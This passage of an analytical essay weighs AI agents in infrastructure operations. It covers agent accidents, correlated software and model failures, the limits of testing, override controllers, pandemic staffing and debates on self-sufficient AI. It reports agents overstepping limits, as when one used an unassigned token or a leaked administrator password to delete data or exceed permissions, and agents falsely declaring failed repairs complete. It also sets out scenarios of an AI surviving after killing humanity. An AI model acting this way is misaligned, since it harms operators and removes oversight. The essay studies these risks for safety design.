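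A person with the same permissions could have caused any of these accidents, and an AWS engineer did cause an outage with a mistyped command in 2017. If Amazon's account of Kiro is right, narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption whether a person or an agent was doing the work. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. Permissions also explain only how the agent was able to delete a working environment, not why it did so when many engineers would treat deletion as a last resort.

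The agent's own choices are easier to see at PocketOS. When its login failed, it could have stopped and asked for the right details, but it used a token that nobody had given it for the job. An impatient engineer might do the same, but would probably wonder what the token was for and might notice the volume's name before deleting it. Nobody watching could have stepped in within nine seconds, so human supervision would have helped only if the agent had needed approval before deleting anything.

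Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models ordinary database tasks with hidden hazards, and in some trials they left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Two of the models saw the password in 104 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that their own permissions did not allow. In at least about a fifth of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns. People taking over would then have more to work out.

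In their experiment, with standard settings, the share of trials with permanent data loss ranged from 3% to 17% depending on the model and from 0% to 15% depending on the database program, so the two mattered about equally. More than half of the losses involved only a spare copy of one table, so these rates overstate the harm. They make a database tool, and they did not test the large models that companies are more likely to use.

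Stricter permissions removed some hazards, but most of the setups still let agents delete individual records because ordinary work requires it. Backups were more effective. They restored all the protected records when a script made the same mistakes on four database programs that had the recommended backups. PocketOS kept its backups where the agent could delete them along with the original. After the accident, Railway began delaying deletions so that people have time to cancel them.

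### What Tane and Hochstein disagree about

Companies already sell agents of the kind Tane proposes, though he expected most teams not to adopt the idea. Clark and colleagues list such products, including Devin Oncall, which its maker advertises as answering alerts first and passing them to a person when needed.

Hochstein fears that agents will make some incidents worse because their behaviour is hard to predict, and he expects this to get harder as models improve. He argues that people know how to work with reasonable colleagues, but that a colleague who broke through security controls to finish a task would seem unreasonable. His example is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which AI agents pursued their goals in ways that no person would have expected.

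The test results support part of this. Tane's plan works only if an agent can detect when it has failed. In Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 attempts. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these, and only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent that behaved this way on duty would close the incident instead of calling anyone. However, these agents had an hour to finish and could not call a person. None of the benchmarks described here gives an agent credit for handing a fault over to a person, although Tane's plan depends on agents doing so.

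Hochstein's prediction about better models has less support. The newest models made more successful repairs, and they did not all fail in the same way. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Claude Fable 5.1 and several others more often changed things they should not have. An operator who replaced one model with another might therefore have to learn a new set of weaknesses, but this does not show that any single model has become harder to predict.

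Hochstein also imagines people struggling against agents that keep making changes. Companies could reduce this risk with a simple rule that suspends the agents' permissions as soon as a person takes over, provided the permissions can still be suspended during the failure.

Results from real operations would be better evidence than tests, but researchers have published few. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes within strict limits. The survey found no controlled comparison of recovery and harm in a live service for either of those two. It left out marketing claims and covered work published up to August 2026, so companies may be using agents more widely than it suggests.

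Without such results, nobody can calculate an accident rate from the known accidents. Four deletions would be an excellent record over a million repairs but an alarming one over a thousand. Companies have little reason to announce that an agent restarted a server correctly, so public reports omit almost all of the successes, and probably some accidents too.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 incidents a year, and its staff fix each one in an hour. It then puts agents in charge. The agents fix 950 incidents in ten minutes each. They hand another 40 to staff after ten minutes, and staff fix each of those in another hour. The agents make the remaining ten worse, and each of these lasts 13 hours.

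| | Staff only | Agents first |
|---|---|---|
| Total disruption per year | 1,000 hours | about 335 hours |
| Longest incident | 1 hour | 13 hours |
| Harm, if it grows with the square of the duration | 1,000 | about 1,770 |

The agents are three times better by total hours, even though they cause ten of the incidents that Hochstein fears. If harm grows with the square of an incident's length, they are worse. In reality, some human repairs also take many hours, which would narrow or reverse the difference. Tane and Hochstein could both be right about how the agents behave and still disagree about whether to use them, because Tane is thinking mostly of the 950 incidents and Hochstein of the ten.

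Designers may be able to shorten those ten by limiting agents to actions they can undo. Stratus, a research agent, reverses a failed repair before it tries another. With Sonnet 4.6, it had the highest repair rate in SREGym, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to this feature. When they added unrelated disturbances, Stratus's rate fell to 61%, below Claude Code's 76%.

Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects, as the long overload at AWS showed. Undoing changes also works better for software than for physical equipment. A hosting company can delay a deletion for a few days, but a dam operator can't take back water that a program has already released.

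## Whether independently built software fails at the same time

Running different software at different sites can keep one flaw from stopping them all, but only if the programs fail at different times. Two companies with different control software may still depend on the same supplier, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Even programs with no code in common can fail together, because the people or AI models that write them tend to make the same mistakes.

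Engineers first studied this problem when trying to make a single system more reliable. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs run side by side and vote on each answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, independently of one another, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

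In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check 15 mainly geometric conditions on simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program entered the experiment after passing its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

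Knight and Leveson then ran one million further tests on every program and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

To predict how often programs would fail together by chance, the researchers used each program's own failure rate. If the rates are *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the chance that no program fails on a given test is

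P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the programs failed independently, the chance of two or more failing on the same test would be 1 minus P₀ (the chance that none fail) minus the chance that exactly one fails. That gives about 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The actual number was 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once.

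### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the students' programming process casual and said 200 tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment. The critics also thought a six-page specification left little room for different designs. UCLA's own specification was 64 pages long, but some of that length came from dictating the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom.

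UCLA's study of six programs found very few identical faults. However, UCLA published no test of whether the programs failed on the same inputs, and faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. NASA gave the critics the best reply. It collected 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the NASA team.

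The use of students remains a weakness, though UCLA used them too. The critics were also partly right about method. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and others in which better training and stable specifications drastically reduced the number of shared failures. Careful development can therefore make different programs more useful as backups, even if they still don't fail independently.

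The critics also made an objection that matters more for infrastructure, which is that programs that fail in different ways will disagree, so the vote won't produce a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted disagreement as a failure anyway, because a system that gives no answer isn't doing its job. Which view is right depends on whether the system has a safe state it can switch to when the programs disagree. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when their results differed, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state.

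### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

The students named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest. In one part, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. It could do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points was either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these values. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

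Eckhardt and Lee had explained the general effect in 1985, in a model that Almeida and colleagues describe. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input, so that hard inputs have a high θ. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

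For example, suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that every program handles them correctly, and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, two independently written programs both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programmers who use different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues looked for this effect by pairing programs from 14 language models with programs that people had written before such models were common. A pair failed only if both programs failed.

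On one problem, with programs that failed on about one input in 100,000, pairing two human-written programs cut the failure rate 212-fold. Pairing two AI-written programs cut it 119-fold, and pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one cut it 407-fold. If the programs had failed independently, pairing would have cut it 100,000-fold. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed less often than independent programs would, though estimates for such rare failures are unreliable. These results are a reason for infrastructure companies to keep some human-written controllers even after AI models can write adequate ones.

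The theory applies less directly to separate sites than to programs that vote. The 1986 programs all received the same inputs, but two power stations face different conditions on an ordinary day, so a shared weakness may show up at only one of them. Sites risk failing together when one event, such as a heatwave or a regional blackout, gives them all the same hard input at once.

### The 1986 problem given to AI agents

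*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The researchers used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. The table compares their results with those from 1986.

| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
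| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row is the predicted number of shared failures divided by the number of possible pairs, then multiplied by three because each voting group contains three pairs.

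The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting cut the agents' average failures by a factor of only three, compared with about 18 for the students. Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' tools and in all three languages.

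Voting protected well against a single bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting gave no protection when two of the three programs had made the common mistake. Ron and colleagues see the results as support for using several programs, since 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. For infrastructure, the 32% of groups that did fail are a serious problem, because the largest failures come from mistakes that many sites share.

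### How often language models make the same mistake

Companies could also use different AI models as operators at different sites. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
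| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Comparing this agreement with random choice overstates its significance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate the result, since accurate models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

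Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found by contrast that stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests each program failed. Overall, 66% of pairs still failed together significantly more often than chance would explain on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

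The type of task may explain the disagreement, and so may the choice of models, since Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest ones. Their results on the value of diversity are discouraging. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. No combination of models beat the best single model.

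*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. These correlations are weak evidence of shared flaws, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

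### Using one model to check another

A company might have a second model approve each repair that an AI agent proposes. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such a plan depends on safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

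Language models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

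n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.56, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On another set of 300 pairs, their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average of the three.

Suppose an agent proposes a wrong repair 8% of the time, and a checker from another company also errs 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would approve about 8% of the wrong repairs. If they erred together 7.7 times as often, it would approve about 62%. The real figure could be much better or worse, because judging written responses is different from judging repairs, but a company that assumed independence would greatly overestimate its protection.

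Choosing a less similar checker helps only up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were only weakly correlated (0.07) with those of five smaller models that anyone can download. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, so they would block many good repairs. Using a different kind of AI may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and two specialised judging models tended to make the same errors.

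Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models' answers marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. A safer checker would use different evidence, for example by testing the repair on a copy of the system and measuring whether service recovers. That test would miss a problem that the copy didn't reproduce.

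### Why testing cannot settle the question

American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures of critical aircraft systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours. In 1991, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can show by testing that software meets that standard. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in 1993.

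If failures happen at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, engineers need a test so long that software failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of passing. This gives

t = ln(100) × 1,000,000,000, or about 4.6 billion hours.

Ten thousand copies running day and night would need about 53 years to complete the test. A single failure would extend it, and any change to the software would restart it, because the new version has no operating record. Cloud and AI companies change their software far more often than once every 53 years.

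Knight and Leveson estimated that the million tests in their 1986 experiment represented about 20 years of use. For the six programs that never failed, this gives 99% confidence of fewer than one failure in about 36,000 hours. The aviation standard is nearly 28,000 times stricter, so ordinary testing falls far short of showing that a program meets it.

A very low failure rate would be much easier to demonstrate if programs failed independently. If two programs each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing ten thousand copies of each could demonstrate the individual rates in less than a day. But engineers would also have to show that the failures were independent, and at such low rates this would take about as long as testing the pair together for 4.6 billion hours. Butler and Finelli concluded that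 neither experiments nor expert opinion could justify assuming independence.

Running more copies also helps less than the calculation suggests. Ten thousand controllers running for a year supply ten thousand years of evidence about faults that depend on local conditions, but only one year of evidence about faults triggered by a continent-wide heatwave, because they all run during the same year. In the hundred-site example, automation breaks even at one joint failure every 5,300 years. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence would take more than 24,000 years.

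### A simple program that overrides a complex one

The main alternative is to limit the damage that a failure of the complex software can do. A much simpler program takes over if the system approaches a dangerous limit, as on a driverless metro. It has few inputs and possible actions, so engineers can often prove mathematically that it follows its rules, which they can't do for a large AI model.

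Suppose an AI agent controls the valve that fills a water tank. The level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and the valve takes five minutes to close. A simple program reads the level once a minute and closes the valve when the water is within 12 centimetres of the top. The level can rise 2 centimetres between readings and 10 more while the valve closes, so the tank can't overflow, whatever the agent does. This proof assumes that the sensor is accurate, the valve works, the figure for the fastest rise is correct, and the agent can't change the program. The last assumption is worth checking because, in one accident, an agent used a stray access token to delete PocketOS's database.

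This arrangement also makes testing more practical. If the agent approaches the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the simple program fails in one of every million such cases, the tank overflows about once in a billion hours. Showing that the simple program is that reliable takes about 4.6 million successful trials, which a simulator could run. However, the calculation assumes that whatever misled the agent doesn't also disable the simple program. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, they will fail together, so the simple program needs its own sensor and power supply.

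An override protects only against dangers that its designers can express as limits. Its response must also be safe for the whole system. In 2025, Spain's power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which spread the blackout. Engineers therefore have to check what happens when many overrides act at once, which is much harder than proving that one works.

An override also cannot choose a new plan. If a burst main drains the tank, a simple program can close a valve to save the remaining water, but somebody must decide which districts lose their supply, whether a hospital can manage until tankers arrive, and which pipe to repair first. An AI agent could propose a plan, and the simple program could reject any step that would overfill a tank or burst a pipe. But the program could still accept a plan that sent all the water to the wrong district, because such a plan could stay within every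 limit.

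## Infrastructure that would run without any people

If no crew could come to fix a burst water main, a machine would have to dig it up and repair it, or the district would have no water. Researchers have studied infrastructure without people to run it for two reasons. Some fear a pandemic so deadly that crews would die, fall ill or refuse to leave home. Others want to know when AI systems could keep themselves running, because until then an AI that wiped out humanity would also cut off its own electricity.

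### The workers who are hardest to replace

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) describes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which a lethal and highly contagious virus appears in several travel hubs at once. Essential services break down because workers are justifiably afraid of catching it.

No recent pandemic has been that severe, so the evidence comes from milder or smaller outbreaks. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues cite the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Far fewer people caught Ebola than COVID-19, but Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because of fear.

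Mulhall and colleagues wrote their study for ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after disasters. They reviewed surveys and industry documents to learn which jobs matter most, and interviewed four people with experience managing operations, three academics and one NGO specialist.

| Sector | Jobs that cause most concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Control-room operators and technicians, and the specialists who refuel nuclear plants | One infection can send a whole shift into quarantine |
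| Water | Operators, technicians and drivers | During COVID-19, a third of US utilities had staff shortages and effects on operations, and 40% had trouble hiring |
| Telecommunications | Operators and technicians in data centres | Most data centres had trouble keeping critical staff, both before and during COVID-19 |
| Food | Specialised transport workers, who are hard to replace, and processing staff, who are easily infected | US meat processing fell by 40% at its lowest point |

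The water figures come from an October 2021 American Water Works Association survey of utilities about the pandemic's effects on them. The utilities coped with these shortages, so the survey shows where strain appears first but not how many absences would stop the water supply.

Control rooms are vulnerable because few people can do the work and those people sit close together. Suppose a control centre has five teams of four and needs two teams a day to cover 12-hour shifts. Each worker has a 3% chance of catching the virus each day, which is extremely high, and one case sends the whole team home for 14 days. For simplicity, workers who recover can catch the virus again. A team then works for about nine days on average before someone falls ill, so it is available about 38% of the time and the centre has 1.9 teams on an average day. If only the infected worker went home, about 70% of the staff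 would be available, enough for three and a half teams. Separating the operators from one another could therefore help almost as much as hiring more of them.

Failures could also spread through the workforce. ALLFED describes a spiral in which people who lose water or electricity catch the virus more often, more workers fall ill, and more utilities fail. Mulhall and colleagues cite some evidence for the first link, an estimate that a full ban on disconnecting households would have reduced US COVID-19 infections by 9% and deaths by 15%.

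### Respirators and beds instead of robots

Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 27 million vital workers, people who can't work from home and whom society needs to keep its basic functions running. Ordinary disposable masks would not protect people who work indoors against a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The vital workers would need about 33 million better respirators in the first three months, but hospital, military and national stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. Adding every suitable respirator in factories, shops and private workplaces brings the total to 7.1 million. These estimates are rough, but even the top of the range for supply, 12 million, is below the bottom of the range for need, 16 million.

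The study makes five proposals:

1. Move respirators from businesses that can close to workers who can't stop.
2. Clean the air in workplaces and keep shifts apart.
3. House vital workers on site.
4. Protect workers whose poverty or legal status puts them at greater risk.
5. Plan how to supply food and water if infrastructure collapses anyway.

Automation is not among them, although the study recommends as much remote working as possible and postponing less urgent maintenance. The omission makes sense for plans carried out after an outbreak has begun, because nobody could install and test new control systems in a few weeks. The study does not assess automating more of the work years in advance.

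Automation alone would have to replace nearly four-fifths of vital workers, including many in farming and healthcare, to bring the need for respirators down to the 7.1 million available. A more modest aim would be to let control-room staff work from separate places, since a small number of them keep a large system running.

One advantage of housing staff on site is that companies have already done it. During COVID-19, some workers lived for about a month at water treatment works, electricity facilities and factories that made materials for protective equipment. In some cases a second team quarantined at home before taking over. ALLFED doubts that this would be easy on a much larger scale, citing the protests when a Chinese iPhone factory with 200,000 employees locked down. It wants employers to attract volunteers with high pay and good housing instead of forcing people to stay.

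### How long power stations run unattended

Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without its staff. The most detailed estimate comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an answer in the advice column *The Straight Dope* to a reader who asked how long his electricity would last in a zombie film. SDStaff Una drew on many months in power-station control rooms and on conversations with other specialists. The answer covers the United States and Canada, and is undated but was written after the 2003 blackout.

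| Type of plant | Estimated time unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | A critical alarm every one to three hours, and coal bunkers that need refilling |
| Gas turbine with a steam stage | A day or two | More controls and moving parts, and falling pipeline pressure |
| Simple gas turbine | Up to about three days | Pipeline pressure, which might last one to three days |
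| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An event that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The figure for simple gas turbines is based partly on Una's experience working at a plant that ran for three days at a time with almost no attention. Operators still lowered its output at night and raised it in the morning.

The grid would fail sooner than most of its plants. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the two countries would have no power after 24 hours. Coal supplied about half of US electricity at the time, so the remaining plants could not have met demand once the coal plants stopped. Gas pipelines also depend on electrical equipment, so a blackout could cut off fuel to working plants.

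This is one engineer's guess, made when coal supplied a much larger share of US electricity. The decline in coal might help the grid last longer. Wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries, but the Iberian blackout showed how quickly badly matched settings can bring down a grid that uses a lot of them, even with operators on duty. The order of the plants in the table is more believable than the number of hours, because it follows from how much fuel each kind of plant has on hand and how often it needs adjusting.

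Hydroelectric stations already come closest to running without people. According to *Hydropower generation* (Lavy, 2004), they operate fully automatically. Stations with little storage adjust to the river's flow, while a remote centre controls those that supply power at peak times. *Without a human at the controls* (www1.ru, 2026) describes a new Russian centre that runs three stations with a combined capacity of 55.4 megawatts. Despite the title, people at the centre coordinate all three.

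A remote centre needs fewer people but puts them in one room, so in a pandemic, one infection there could leave three stations without operators instead of one. The centre also depends on its communications. According to Practical Engineering (2022), phones and the internet might not last long in a blackout, while radio and television stations often have enough fuel and supplies for staff to keep broadcasting for weeks.

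Sending people to a remote station only when it needs them is an old problem. Dy Liacco, Mowrey and Villena (1983), in *Advanced Technology for the Control of an Unattended, Hydro Power Plant*, noted that a second backup computer works well where staff are present but doesn't solve this problem. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* reports that a hydroelectric company reviewed its own plants and concluded that they didn't need operators around the clock, provided it first modified the equipment, trained its staff, repaired existing faults and found another way to watch for fires and intruders. An "unattended" plant is thus one that usually has nobody in the building but still has a crew within reach.

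Rules for boilers use the word in a similar way. Bosch designs its large steam and hot-water boilers to run for at most 72 hours without constant supervision. Austrian rules in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2012), the country's official gazette, provide for daily checks of such boilers and a wider inspection every six months. Industrial boilers might well run for longer than these safety limits allow, but the limits suggest that engineers are unwilling to leave hot, pressurised equipment alone for more than a few days.

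A nuclear plant still needs people after it shuts down, because its fuel continues to give off heat. In a simulation that US regulators presented in 2009, radiation escaped from a Pennsylvania plant less than a day after it lost all electrical power, according to Electricity Forum's *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors*. American plants have since acquired portable pumps and generators, but staff have to connect them. A grid that collapsed with nobody present would also stay down, because no one could carry out a black start.

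Some warning would make a great difference, since even a few isolated workers can evidently achieve much more than none. Una expected that a shrinking staff could split the grid into islands, cut off the least important areas, and switch off alarms that shut plants down unnecessarily. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before refuelling, and coal plants could stretch 45 to 60 days of fuel to six months.

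### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

The grid could run without those few workers if machines could do their jobs. Cotra (2026) proposes a still more demanding milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that every human suddenly dies, and calls an AI population self-sufficient if it, together with its chips, power plants and robots, could then keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

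For AI to become self-sufficient, robots would at first have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. A power grid doesn't have to grow or produce its own chips, so it could become fully autonomous before AI became self-sufficient. But its transformers and circuit breakers wear out, so over several decades it would need factories and mines that also ran without people.

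Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives both writers' reasons.

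Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is holding robots back. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra suspects that these are not very useful mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, progress in AI could suddenly make the existing robots valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

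Lee worries even more about durability. A robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out is not worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades. Frequent breakdowns would also limit a population of robots that had to repair one another. If a robot works for *w* days between breakdowns, and each repair takes *r* days of another robot's work, including making the parts, repairs take up *r/w* of the robots' time. If robots broke down every seven days and each repair took two days, repairs would take up 29% of their time. If each repair took more than seven days, the robots could not keep up even if they did nothing else.

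They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings keep a particular machine working would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

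Cotra's second answer is a stronger form of step three of the infrastructure argument, since it relies on general competence to handle unexpected problems. It is more convincing for a factory than for a grid. A factory can waste a thousand wafers while its operators learn, but a grid operator learning by trial and error could cause a blackout with each mistake.

Finally, Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables, or fixing a machine at a mine in Chile. He thinks a modern civilisation would still need far more than a few thousand people because these tasks are scattered around the world. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if robots did most of the physical work.

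Both could be right under different conditions, because the number of people still needed depends largely on how long a broken site can wait. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 sites with 20 workers each, or two million in all, and robots take over 99% of the work. That leaves enough work for 20,000 people. If someone must be present at every site at all times, each site needs about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, and the country needs 420,000. If most faults can wait a few hours, so that one person can cover 20 sites, the country needs 21,000.

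Lee and Cotra made their forecasts without detailed models. Lee bases his on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the interview, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The hardware worked, but the robots still weren't everywhere by the time of the interview. Waymo's software once handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the next improvements would take. Cotra bases her forecast on the enormous demand for AI chips, which gives companies a strong reason to automate chip production. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

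Lee's examples are the better guide for public infrastructure. In 2026, the US air traffic network still had routers that had been due for replacement 20 years earlier. A chip manufacturer with impatient customers might move much faster, so AI companies could have factories that are largely automated while ordinary water utilities still rely on human crews.

Lee accepts that AI could make all the high-level decisions a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. People with cameras and earpieces would do the physical work as instructed, though he hopes they would refuse. Such infrastructure would still depend on human labour, so a pandemic could stop it.

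Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a very intelligent AI develops tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat like bacteria. Lee thinks this might take decades. For the robot route, they largely agree on what to watch, including the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands. Cotra also wants someone to count how many people today's AI systems depend on. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees.

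### Whether machines could outlast the grid

An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The grid would fail, and the AI's specialised chips would last only about five to seven years. The AI could practise every necessary skill beforehand, but people would notice it running a power grid or a chip factory more easily than they would notice deception. A reader objected that the essay didn't try to find solutions from the AI's point of view and so overstated the obstacles.

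Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looked for ways to run infrastructure without people in an online exchange with a critic. In his scenario, all humans have died, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip with a solar panel and operates two robots remotely. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar cells last about 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI would have a long time to learn to make new ones, perhaps with methods much simpler than today's but too slow for current manufacturers.

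The critic replied that power stations need constant maintenance and the grid would collapse within days, so the AI would run out of electricity before it could build anything. Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic had missed this. He conceded that with solar panels the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. He still thought that AI systems dependent on the grid would have to automate much of the economy before they could do without people.

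So they agreed about a small group of machines with its own power but not about industrial civilisation. Much depends on how many chips such an AI would need. If a chip uses 700 watts and a solar panel supplies an average of 80 watts over day and night, one chip needs about nine panels and some batteries, which two robots might manage. An AI that needed 10,000 chips would require nearly 90,000 panels. Byrnes's scenario also requires at least as much improvisation as running the grid does, since it assumes that the AI and its robots could solve practical problems nobody had prepared them for, such as rewiring home solar panels that shut off when the grid fails.

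The scenario suggests a way to keep ordinary infrastructure running longer without people. A water pump with its own solar panels and battery can keep working after a distant power station fails, and a fault in one pump doesn't stop the others. Each pump still needs a mechanic eventually, but the mechanic has more time to arrive.

### Failures that people could no longer repair

People might survive but lose the ability to run things themselves. In 2019, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, described a future in which AI systems handle much of the economy, law enforcement and government. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few of them to malfunction. This puts other systems in conditions they were not trained for, and they malfunction too. Eventually, society reaches a point where it could not recover from such a "correlated automation failure".

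That point could arrive without anyone noticing. If a failure stops *N* sites, a crew can restart *r* sites a day by hand, and people can manage for *T* days without them, the number of crews needed is

N / (r × T).

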